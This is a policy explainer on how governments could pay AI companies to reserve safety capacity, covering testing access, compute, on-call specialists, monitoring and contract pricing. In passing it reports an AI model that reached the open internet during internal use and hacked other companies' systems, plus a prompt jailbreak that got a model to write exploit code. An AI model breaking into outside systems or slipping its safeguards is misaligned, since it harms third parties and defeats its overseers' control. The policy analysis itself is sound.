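# Government purchase commitments for AI safety capabilities held by private companies

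## What a purchase commitment is and why AI safety might need one

A purchase commitment is a government's promise to buy a stated product or service on stated terms. Governments have long used such promises to keep vaccine plants, ships and aircraft ready for emergencies, and could also use them for advanced AI. A few private companies have much of the expertise, computing power and model access that a government would need to test or repair an AI system quickly, and they normally use them for their own business.

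*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, describes an example of this difficulty. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Amazon researchers then found a way to bypass its safeguards with prompts, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code to exploit one. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. It then trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, tested the new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls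 on June 30.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Either way, the engineers, the computing power and the model all belonged to Anthropic. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and it decided how many to move. Officials could ask for help or forbid the company to offer the model, but no public contract gave them a right to call on its engineers.

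After the episode, Anthropic pledged dedicated teams for shared government priorities and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The announcement doesn't specify a quantity, price or duration, all of which a purchase commitment would set.

### The definitions, and some neighboring instruments

Safety capability means people, computing power, model access or tools that someone can use to test, secure or correct AI systems, or to defend against their misuse. A reservation contract is a purchase commitment in which the government pays a supplier to keep capacity ready, whether or not the government uses it. The government pays a regular standby fee for this readiness, and a further call price when it uses the capacity. For example, a government might pay an AI company a monthly standby fee to keep twenty safeguard engineers and a block of computing power available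 at two days' notice, plus a call price for each week it uses them. If no emergency comes, the government pays only the standby fee, just as a town pays for a fire brigade even when there are no fires.

An advance market commitment is a purchase commitment for something that does not exist yet. The Belfer Center (2024), a research center at Harvard, describes it as a binding contract that guarantees a first market for a product once someone develops it. Private companies pay for the research, and the government's promise to buy gives them a reason to risk the money. A government might use one for a reliable test of whether a model is deceiving its evaluators, if it could specify what counts as reliable.

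| Instrument | What the government pays for | When it pays | What it can call on in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Research that the recipient proposes | Up front or in stages, mostly whatever the result | Usually nothing |
| Prize | A result that meets a published target | After someone achieves it | The winning result, if the rules grant rights to it |
| Ordinary service contract | Work it needs now | As the supplier delivers | More work, if the supplier has people free |
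| Advance market commitment | A product that does not exist yet | Once the product exists and meets the specification | The product, once it exists |
| Reservation contract | Capacity that stays ready | Regularly, with a call price on top | The reserved capacity |

One example of a grant program is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It is run by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. GovConExec reported that the fund held more than $36.3 million after pledges from OpenAI and Microsoft, and that its first round made 60 grants in eight countries. These grants may produce valuable research, but a research grant does not oblige anyone to stop their other work and help when a model goes wrong.

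A prize is more similar to an advance market commitment, since in both the supplier loses the money it invested if it fails. According to the Belfer Center, the difference is that a prize winner is paid once, while a supplier that succeeds under an advance market commitment gets continuing purchases from the government.

News searches in early December 2026 found no government that had signed a long-term reservation contract for AI safety capabilities. A secret contract is possible. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reported in August that the administration was dealing with companies on unpublished measures. Governments have announced looser arrangements, namely voluntary testing agreements, research grants, and ordinary contracts to use AI products.

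### Why companies may supply too little

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that makes its model harder to misuse pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to non-customers, such as a hospital that an attacker would otherwise have hacked. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats AI risk as a market failure of this kind, in which companies neither measure the risks properly nor price the harm to others. The think tank IFP warned in August 2026 that competitive pressure to stay at the frontier could also keep companies from investing in better monitoring and control of their models.

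The argument is old and general, and it does not tell us which companies underinvest, or by how much. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works it out for one particular market. A single provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. The model lowers the firms' production costs but also causes accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice about a canceled booking. In the main version only the firms bear the cost of accidents. Events run in this order:

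1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, which Tsoy measures as data for safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *n* is the provider's safety investment and *k* is the firm's own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, and *b* scales the added cost of imperfect training. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's task, and β measures how fast extra data reduces accidents. Each firm benefits from the provider's investment and its own, but not from other firms'.

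Tsoy concludes from this that the provider invests too little in safety. A safer model is worth more to each firm, so the provider can charge more for it, but bargaining leaves it only a share of the gain. If the firms pay by subscription and still do some safety training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximize the whole industry's profit, where φ is its bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1. If φ and ρ are both one half (illustrative values, not estimates), the provider invests about a quarter of that amount. The firms would collectively gain by paying the provider to invest more, but they don't do so because each bargains separately.

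Tsoy finds the opposite for the competing firms. They generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. When Tsoy also counts the benefit to consumers of cheaper goods, the firms overinvest only where competition is intense. That measure still leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents.

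In the model, a government subsidy to the provider may not increase the total amount of safety training. As long as the provider's customers do some safety training of their own, they cut it back by as much as the provider adds, so the subsidy only makes safety cheaper. It raises the total only when the provider already does so much that its customers do none. This suggests that a government should pay for work that those customers would not otherwise do themselves. Defending strangers against misuse of an AI model seems a better candidate than making a travel chatbot more careful.

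Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, the sort that more training data steadily reduces, and excludes catastrophic risks. Governments, however, would mostly want reserved capacity for severe events. It is reasonable to expect a larger shortfall there, since most victims of a catastrophe are not customers and no access fee reflects their losses, but this expectation comes from the general argument about externalities, not from Tsoy's equations. The model also contains no data on what companies spend. Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff before launch, which shows that a company will sometimes invest heavily without any government payment, at least when it has a release to protect.

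Expert opinion gives some further support, more for long programs than for any particular contract. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research (*Expert Survey*, 2025). Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Eight others scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve in two years. These included controlling access to models and protecting the keys that guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). O'Brien and colleagues think these eight areas need larger programs lasting several years. Only a handful of people rated each area, so the ranking is rough.

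### Who might buy

CAISI is the obvious American customer, since it already tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies, but it is small and would currently struggle to sign a large contract. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, but the older name is still more familiar.

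UK AISI does similar work for the British government and already pays for outside research. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. As a regulator, it can demand some of the information that others would have to buy. It also gets technical support from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

Defense departments have far more money and long experience of paying for readiness. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that in spring 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. Those agreements cover the military use of AI, not reserving people to fix it.

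### Building, requiring, compelling or buying

Building the capability inside government gives officials the most control and independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes something close to this, in which the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess advanced models. These centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would judge. Hiring is the hard part, because leading AI researchers in private companies can earn nearly $1 million a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, and agencies pay much less. Even a well-staffed public laboratory would need the company's model, and often the company's knowledge of how it trained that model.

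A legal requirement covers every developer, including one that would refuse to sell, and leaves most of the cost with the companies. In Tsoy's model, an enforced minimum level of safety never lowers investment and can raise it without a subsidy, although a very strict minimum cuts profits and can drive the provider out of the market. The US government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. The executive order of June 2, 2026 invites developers to submit certain models for up to 30 days of review before release and, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out, expressly creates no licensing requirement. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the export controls, went further and called for a transparent statutory process through which the government could block unsafe releases. Requirements work best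 for duties that legislators can describe beforehand, such as running a given test or reporting an incident. A duty to keep enough good engineers free for an unknown problem is much harder to write and would be hard for an inspector to check.

Compelling a company to act in an emergency is the fastest route and needs no advance payment. The June controls took effect at once, but they relied on what Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls an unprecedented use of export-control law. Such an order can take a model out of use but does not by itself repair it, and the government still depended on Anthropic's cooperation for the new classifier.

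Buying suits only skilled work that a government needs rarely, at short notice, and from people who already know the system. The standby fee compensates the company for holding staff and chips back from commercial work, and the contract gives officials a right to call on them without first having to prove an emergency or win an argument. In return, the public pays the fee even in years when the government doesn't need the work.

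When a government needs a capability constantly, buying it is usually a worse choice than developing it in-house. A government that tests models every week should employ testers, if it can recruit them. Buying is also a poor substitute for law when the aim is a minimum standard for everyone, because the company with the worst practices may decline to sell. Payment can also do harm if companies come to expect a fee for precautions they would otherwise have paid for themselves.

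The need for independence is another reason for a government to look beyond the AI company itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR argues that outside researchers should lead or closely review investigations of serious AI incidents, and should be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts and interview staff. A government could reserve that access from the company, but it should not pay the company to investigate its own failure alone.

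Price is the remaining weakness. The Belfer Center finds that advance market commitments work best when the technical milestones are well understood and enough competitors exist to offer several paths to success. Some safety tools may meet those conditions, because many firms and laboratories can build an evaluation or a monitoring system. Repairs to a particular company's model don't meet them. Only Anthropic could retrain the classifier that guards Fable 5, so a government that wanted to reserve that work would have no rival bids to help it judge whether the fee was fair.

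## What a government can reserve from an AI company

Only the company that developed a model can repair it, but a government may want other things from AI companies, some of which are easier to specify and price. The main candidates are access to unreleased models, computing time, specialists on call, research on alignment (making models behave as intended) and monitoring, and strong models for people who defend computer networks. A contract for any of them needs a unit, such as an hour of computing or a week of an engineer's time, because neither side can price or check a promise of "help in an emergency". The terms in this table are illustrations, not terms from an actual contract.

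| What the government reserves | Unit | How soon it must be available | How officials could check | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Testing days on a named model, including a version with reduced safeguards | Weeks before release, and within hours of an incident | Log in and run a known test | With each new model, often within months |
| Computing time | Hours on a stated type of chip, at a stated level of security | Hours or days | Start a real job without warning | Within a few years, as better chips arrive |
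| Specialists on call | Weeks of work by people in named roles, with security clearances | One or two days | Call them in for a drill | Within months, as people move and models change |
| Alignment and monitoring research | A year of a team's work, with a stated amount of computing | Months for research, minutes for a monitoring alert | Inspect computing records, or stage a harmless incident | Within months for work on one model, later for general methods |
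| Strong models for cyber defenders | Accounts for named organizations, with a usage allowance | Before attackers have anything similar | Ask defenders to use their accounts | As soon as attackers catch up |

### Access to unreleased models

The US government already gets this access, apparently for free. In August 2024 CAISI, then named the AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older agreements continue on updated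 terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*), so five companies now take part.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a public model refuses to help plan a cyberattack, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

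NIST mentions no payment in either announcement, and searches in early December 2026 found no source that does. The government has disclosed so little that outsiders can't tell how many days of access a company must provide or what happens if it withdraws. The Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that the White House had settled another voluntary framework, for testing models' hacking abilities. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records about the government's voluntary testing framework, but officials declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information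 on AI Testing Framework*.

NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements after CAISI and UK AISI tested their systems under unpaid agreements. But such agreements are voluntary (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*), so a company under commercial pressure could shorten the testing period or stop taking part. A paid contract could guarantee a minimum number of testing days, the versions to be tested, and an engineer to answer the testers' questions. The fee might be modest, since the company has already built the model and would mainly need compensation for staff time, some computing and the risk of a leak.

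CAISI may also have too few people to use much more access, such as fifty reserved testing days on every new model. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

When access begins also matters, because companies use powerful models internally before releasing them. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), discusses an OpenAI model that reached the open internet during internal use and hacked into other companies' systems. It notes that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. A right to test models "before release" would not help with a model that causes damage months before release, or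 one that the company never plans to release. It would be safer to start the right when employees begin using the model for their own work. The report also recommends that CAISI place staff inside the companies, where they could see major research projects and internal uses of AI. A contract could provide for this by specifying how many officials the company will host and which systems they may see.

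### Computing time

Computing time looks like the simplest thing to reserve, since companies already sell it by the hour. In a May 26 letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer argued for a reserve of "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical operators that is ready before the government needs it (Lehane, 2026). He argues that models improve within months but new computing capacity takes much longer to build, so a government that orders it after a jump in capabilities will get it too late. Los Alamos National Laboratory could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research once the model was available because it already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado.

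Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency stock of oil, while granting that the two differ. One difference is that oil keeps for years, while an hour of unused computing is lost and chips lose value as better ones arrive. Leaving thousands of chips idle in case of an emergency would therefore be very expensive.

A cheaper contract would give the government a right to interrupt the company's use of the chips. The company would run its ordinary work on them and clear them within, say, six hours of a government request. The standby fee would then cover disruption and occasional lost sales rather than idle machines. This could work well for testing or repairing a commercial model. It is less suitable for classified work, which needs separate, secured machines. Lehane wants this more expensive kind of capacity, dedicated and under government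 control.

OpenAI would gain from the proposal because it sells models that would run on the new hardware. The argument about timing could still be right, but Lehane doesn't estimate how much computing the government needs or what it would cost. He wants the computing mainly for cyber defense and other national security work, and does not discuss testing or repairing AI systems. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has also proposed a compute reserve. Schmidt invests in AI companies, so he too has an interest in government demand for computing.

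The government had a similar idea before the current AI boom. In October 2021, a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve. The reserve would coordinate federal, academic and commercial computers, and people who know how to use them, for any kind of national crisis. NITRD, the federal program for computing research, compares it to the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies. One useful feature is that officials would approve the access rules in advance, which would avoid weeks of paperwork at the start of a crisis.

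Five years after the blueprint, little of the US computing reserve seems to exist. NITRD lists a pilot program office with members from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and two science agencies, and describes it as an initiative to "envision a pathway" to rapid access. It also lists a report on a simulated crisis in December 2024 and a workshop in March 2025, but no later activity and no computers set aside.

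A government should own the hardware for some safety work. Fist and colleagues want testbeds for technology that could verify how a data center is using its chips, in case governments agree to limit some kinds of AI development. Engineers would tamper with components and sometimes break them, which no company would allow on machines that serve its customers. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack can cost over $3 million. An ideal cluster for this work would cost perhaps tens of millions. Fist and colleagues suggest companies contribute some of the equipment.

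### Specialists on call

Federal hiring typically takes months, but an AI crisis could require outside experts within days, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually takes at least six months, and people who aren't US citizens, who make up a large share of the field, can't get one. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, but not from for-profit companies.

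Among other remedies, the institute recommends prearranged agreements and "zero-hour" contracts. Under a zero-hour contract, specialists would go through clearance in advance, keep their usual jobs and start work for the government when it calls them. This is close to a reservation contract for people. The standby fee is a retainer, which would go mainly to the specialists and their employers. The institute also proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a larger pool of cleared experts from companies, universities and nonprofits.

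A contract that reserves weeks of work should also specify the workers' roles and experience, because a company could otherwise satisfy a contract for "twenty engineers" with twenty recent graduates. The government should also ask for a list of names and have it updated regularly, since people change jobs and their security clearances can lapse. A contractor's employee who has not had access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance.

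The biggest difficulty is that the government and the company may need the same people at the same time. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic already had a strong reason to assign its safeguard engineers to the problem, because it had switched off its own product. A reservation contract would have added little labor, but it might have given officials some control over priorities, such as which weakness the engineers fixed first.

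The government gains more extra labor when the emergency involves someone else's system. Suppose criminals use a rival's model to attack hospitals. Engineers from an unaffected company might be free to help, but the rival would not want competitors reading its code and internal records. It would object less to university and nonprofit researchers, although they would know less about how it built the model. A sensible reserve would probably combine the developer's engineers, who know the system, with outsiders who have no stake in the market.

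### Alignment and monitoring research

The IFP report contains the most direct proposal for paying AI companies to do safety work. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to contract with the leading developers to support priority research and security. Their examples are subsidized computing for alignment teams, technology for controlling AI systems and verifying how companies use them, and stronger teams for monitoring models.

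Fist and colleagues would also give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and IFP has previously recommended a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, suggested $50 million to $100 million. A budget of $84 million would not pay for much computing. Assuming each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, a staff of 184 would cost $46 million, leaving $38 million for testing, outside evaluators and every contract with a company.

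A subsidy might also fail to increase research, as in Tsoy's model. An AI company could accept public money for a thousand chips for its alignment team and move a thousand of its own chips back to product development. The contract should therefore pay only for computing above a baseline. Officials would need to know how much computing the company already uses for alignment to set that baseline, but companies disclose little about this. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish a breakdown of their computing use by task. Without one, the government would mostly have to trust the company to use the subsidy for additional research.

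It makes more sense for a government to reserve a company's ability to move resources than to reserve research, because a new alignment team may need months to produce anything useful. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fist and colleagues interpret "pacing" as a conditional plan in which the government would set thresholds for severe risk. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power from the risky research to safety work or to new applications of existing AI.

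A reservation contract could prepare for part of that move. The company and the government would agree in advance how much computing the company would transfer, to which kinds of research, and at what weekly price. Fist and colleagues want guidelines with plans for reallocating researchers and computing while keeping the companies commercially viable, though they don't propose this particular contract. A fixed payment could help keep the companies viable. Deciding when a company had crossed a threshold would be hard, especially if the company supplied the measurements.

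Monitoring is easier to specify. A monitoring team watches what AI agents do and raises an alarm when they do something forbidden, such as breaking into another company's network. The government could pay the company to monitor stated systems around the clock and report incidents within a set time. Officials could then stage a harmless break-in and time the response. The company needs to update its monitoring tools whenever it changes its models, so a yearly inspection would not be enough.

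The case for public payment is weaker here, however. A company that runs powerful agents should arguably pay to monitor them, as a chemical plant pays for its own leak detectors. Public money seems easier to justify for monitoring beyond the company's own needs, such as watching for an attack that spreads across several firms.

### Strong models for cyber defenders

A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, and it is more useful to defenders if they get it first. Lehane describes an OpenAI program, Trusted Access for Cyber, that gives the company's most advanced cyber models to organizations with verified responsibility for defense. Fist and colleagues point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the government's 30-day early access program as ways to find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers get the same capabilities. They doubt that early access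 would work as well in biosecurity, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

Companies already run such programs without a reservation contract, and they have commercial reasons to do so, since a defender who depends on a model may become a customer. A government would pay for access that a company wouldn't otherwise offer, such as accounts for small water utilities, or for a guarantee that access continues in an emergency. The guarantee could be important because a blanket shutdown like Anthropic's in June also takes a model away from defenders. A contract could provide for a separate, restricted service for verified defenders, if the government's own orders allowed it to keep running.

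A government would most naturally reserve accounts with a usage allowance and a head start measured in days. Many organizations would need more than an account. A hospital with two IT workers, for example, may receive a list of three hundred flaws and be unable to fix them within a month. The reserved service should therefore include people who help such organizations with repairs, or it should go to the firms that maintain their software. The head start also shrinks as competing models catch up, so a long contract should cover the supplier's best current model rather than a named one.

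### Paying a company to assess itself

The Pentagon has already bought some risk assessment from AI companies. In July 2025 it signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted, obtained through a lawsuit. The companies mainly agreed to build prototypes for military use. They also agreed to brief officials on their models and likely trends, send engineers and policy experts to simulated crises, and carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". A February 2026 amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military.

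These contracts show that a US agency can buy the work and knowledge of a company's staff along with its software. In the parts The Intercept describes, the Pentagon pays for planned work but has no right to call on reserved staff in an emergency.

The contracts also show why a buyer should define "testing" carefully. One document lists the testing and refinement of special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in the final contract. A government lawyer confirmed that it was, then withdrew the confirmation and said the document was not the final version. Even if the phrase appeared only in a draft, an agency could pay for "model testing" that mostly measures how well the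 model obeys the agency.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the risk forecasts AI companies have offered so far contain little evidence and favor risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She also questioned whether companies whose models had broken into other firms' networks during testing were fit to help design safeguards. In her view, letting companies report on the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes", and independent assessment would serve the public better.

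An AI company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own models. It may lose sales or attract regulation if it reports a serious flaw, but stressing distant dangers may bring it public money or rules that mainly burden its rivals. Because the bias could go in either direction, officials can't correct for it by assuming that things are somewhat worse than the company reports.

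The break-ins are a less decisive argument. They are a good reason not to let a company certify its own safeguards, but an outside investigator would want the company's records of what went wrong and access to the engineers who studied it. Outsiders can't judge the quality of the forecasts the Pentagon received, because The Intercept obtained contracts, not the forecasts themselves.

Forecasts also differ from safety verdicts in that a company has information nobody else has, such as which models it is training and what early versions can do. A government should probably buy that information but treat it like any interested party's testimony. It could ask for specific predictions with dates and probabilities, for example a 40% chance that a model will be able to carry out a given kind of attack by June. Officials could then score the predictions and see whether the company consistently exaggerated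 some risks and played down others.

Independent assessors are the better choice for judging safety, but they need the kind of access to models, records and staff that METR asks for. Fist and colleagues want CAISI to organize a group of outside evaluators, which would help only if those evaluators had that access. The leading developers have accepted outside scrutiny in principle. At the White House in September 2026, they signed a voluntary accord that includes internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

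An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a weaker form of the same conflict of interest, because it will want to be hired again. The government could instead pay the assessor and buy access from the company under a separate contract. Neither payment should depend on the result. The right of access should belong to the government, which would let an assessor of its choice use it. If the company controlled access, an assessor might soften its findings to keep it.

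This arrangement costs more, because the government pays two suppliers and has to protect the company's secrets from people who may later work for a competitor. It also depends on a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies. In spring 2026 the administration pushed out a new CAISI director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company would leave few qualified people, so requiring disclosure and banning current financial interests seem more practical.

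The government may also want an assessment to reach a particular conclusion. According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, and some critics fear officials could alter or mute the staff's findings to please the industry. Others think the closer relationship could bring the center more influence and money. Both the company and the government would find it harder to silence an outside assessor with a contractual right to publish its conclusions, except for details that would help attackers.

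## How the payments work and what a fair price is

Once a government has decided what to reserve, it must choose how to pay for it. Four forms of payment cover most cases, and they differ mainly in what the company must do to be paid and who loses money if the emergency never comes.

| Payment | What it rewards | Who loses if the need never arises | Who loses if costs run over | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
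| Guaranteed minimum purchase | Units delivered | The government, up to the minimum | The company | Computing hours, accounts for cyber defenders |
| Standby fee plus call price | Readiness, then a quick response | The government | The company | Specialists, interruptible computing, emergency testing and repair |
| Flat subscription | Continued access to something useful | The government | The company, including the cost of heavy use | Access to unreleased models, round-the-clock monitoring |
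| Advance market commitment | A new product that meets a specification | Often the company, if payment depends on users wanting the product | The company, which also loses its research money if the product fails | Tools that several firms could build |

Under a guaranteed minimum purchase, the government and the company agree on a price and a minimum quantity, and the company builds enough capacity to deliver that quantity. The government then pays for the minimum even if it orders less. For example, an agency that promised to buy 100,000 chip-hours a month at $3 each would owe $300,000 even in a month when it used only 20,000.

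UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, made this kind of promise after the Zika outbreak of 2015–16, committing to buy about 1.2 million rapid tests over three years if outside laboratories found them accurate enough (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022, *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic*). The developers strongly suggested that the commitment influenced their investments, but no major new outbreak sustained demand for the tests. A government can reduce losses from weak demand by guaranteeing purchases of things it can use in quiet years, such as computing time. A guaranteed minimum is less suitable for specialists, because a team busy with its guaranteed weeks isn't free when a model goes wrong.

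Under a standby fee plus a call price, the government pays a company to keep a team available, then pays a further price if it uses the team. Thornton and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for health emergencies, in which buyers would take options on products (rights to buy them later) instead of committing to the full purchase. The buyer then loses less if it has overestimated the need. The main danger is that the company collects the fee while lending the team to commercial projects, hoping the government won't need it.

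With a flat subscription, the government pays a fixed yearly fee and uses the product as much as it likes. This works well for testing unreleased models, since officials who paid by the day might cut an investigation short to save money. But extra use costs the company money and brings in no revenue, so the company may answer slowly or provide an outdated version. Making part of the fee depend on performance reduces this problem.

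In an advance market commitment, the government first publishes a specification and a price. It buys the product, or subsidizes other people's purchases, only after a supplier has developed it and an independent body has checked it. The promise is open to any supplier that qualifies, whereas the other three forms are usually contracts with a particular company. If every supplier fails, the government pays nothing but doesn't get a product it can use.

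### When both sides would sign

Some simple arithmetic gives the range of fees that a company and a government could both accept for a reservation contract. The company signs if

standby fee + chance of a call × (call price − running cost) ≥ yearly cost.

The running cost is what one call costs the company, including any commercial work that it has to put aside. The yearly cost is the set-up cost, spread over the years of the contract, plus the cost of keeping the capacity ready. The government signs if

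chance of a call × (benefit − call price) ≥ standby fee.

The benefit is the dollar value of the harm a call prevents, compared with what would have happened without the contract. Both conditions assume at most one call a year and ignore interest.

In a hypothetical example, a company offers an emergency unit for testing AI models. Setting up the unit costs $60 million, which the company spreads over a five-year contract at $12 million a year. Keeping it ready costs another $8 million a year, for a total of $20 million a year. Each year there is a 25% chance that the government calls on the unit, and each call costs the company $10 million to carry out. If the call price is also $10 million, the company breaks even on every call and needs a standby fee of $20 million a year.

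The contract is worth signing for the government if 25% of (benefit per use − $10 million) is at least $20 million, which means each use must bring at least $90 million of benefit. If the chance of a call were 10% instead of 25%, each use would have to bring at least $210 million. If it were 50%, $50 million would be enough.

Combining the two conditions removes both the standby fee and the call price:

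chance of a call × (benefit − running cost) ≥ yearly cost.

No mix of payments can make the contract worthwhile for both sides unless this condition holds. When it does, the mix still affects how they share the risk and when the government calls. Suppose they raise the call price to $50 million and cut the standby fee to $10 million. The company still breaks even on average, and the government still needs a benefit of $90 million. But the company now loses $10 million in a year without a call and makes $30 million in a year with one.

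The higher call price also discourages useful calls. If the unit could prevent $30 million of harm in an incident, the government won't pay $50 million to call it, even though the work would cost the company only $10 million. It is therefore better to set the call price near the running cost and let the standby fee cover the rest. But a company that makes no profit on a call has little reason to hurry, so a modest bonus for a fast response may be worth adding.

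The chance of a call and the benefit are much harder to estimate than the costs, because there have been few AI emergencies to learn from. Even if 25% is right, there is about a 24% chance that the government pays $100 million over five years and never uses the unit. Never using it would not by itself show that the contract was a mistake.

The $20 million fee also assumes that the government pays for all five years. If it stopped after two, the company would have recovered only $24 million of its $60 million, so a company worried about this will want a higher fee or a cancellation payment.

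### Why a promise to pay must also secure capacity

Once the company in the example has spent its $60 million, its bargaining position is weaker. If the government then offers a standby fee of $9 million, the company is better off accepting than closing the unit, because keeping it ready costs only $8 million and the $60 million can't be recovered either way. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that expects it will build less capacity, or none.

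*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models a donor that buys vaccines from a single manufacturer. In the model, *c* is the cost of producing one more dose per period, *κ* is the cost per period of the capacity to produce it, and *β* is the manufacturer's share of the gains from bargaining, between 0 and 1. The two sides together gain the most if the manufacturer adds capacity until one more dose is worth *c* + *κ* to the donor. Without an advance commitment, the manufacturer stops adding capacity when one more dose is worth *c* + *κ*/*β* to the donor. If *β* is one half, it behaves as if capacity cost twice as much as it does.

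Kremer and colleagues prove that a fund that adds a subsidy to every vaccine dose until the money runs out may not increase capacity at all. The same reasoning applies to AI testing. Suppose a government puts $100 million into a fund that pays a company an extra $1 million per test. The company empties the fund in five years if it can do twenty tests a year, and in ten years if it can do only ten. As long as the unspent money earns interest, the company loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to hire a second team.

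The flaw is most serious with a single supplier, since intense competition gives firms a reason to build capacity before their rivals claim the money. For a monopoly, Kremer and colleagues find several remedies, each stronger than the one before:

- let the real value of the unspent fund fall over time, so that delay costs the supplier money;
- give the supplier a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it commits to, so that half the target supply earns at most half the fund;
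- write the required capacity into the contract and pay only if the supplier installs it.

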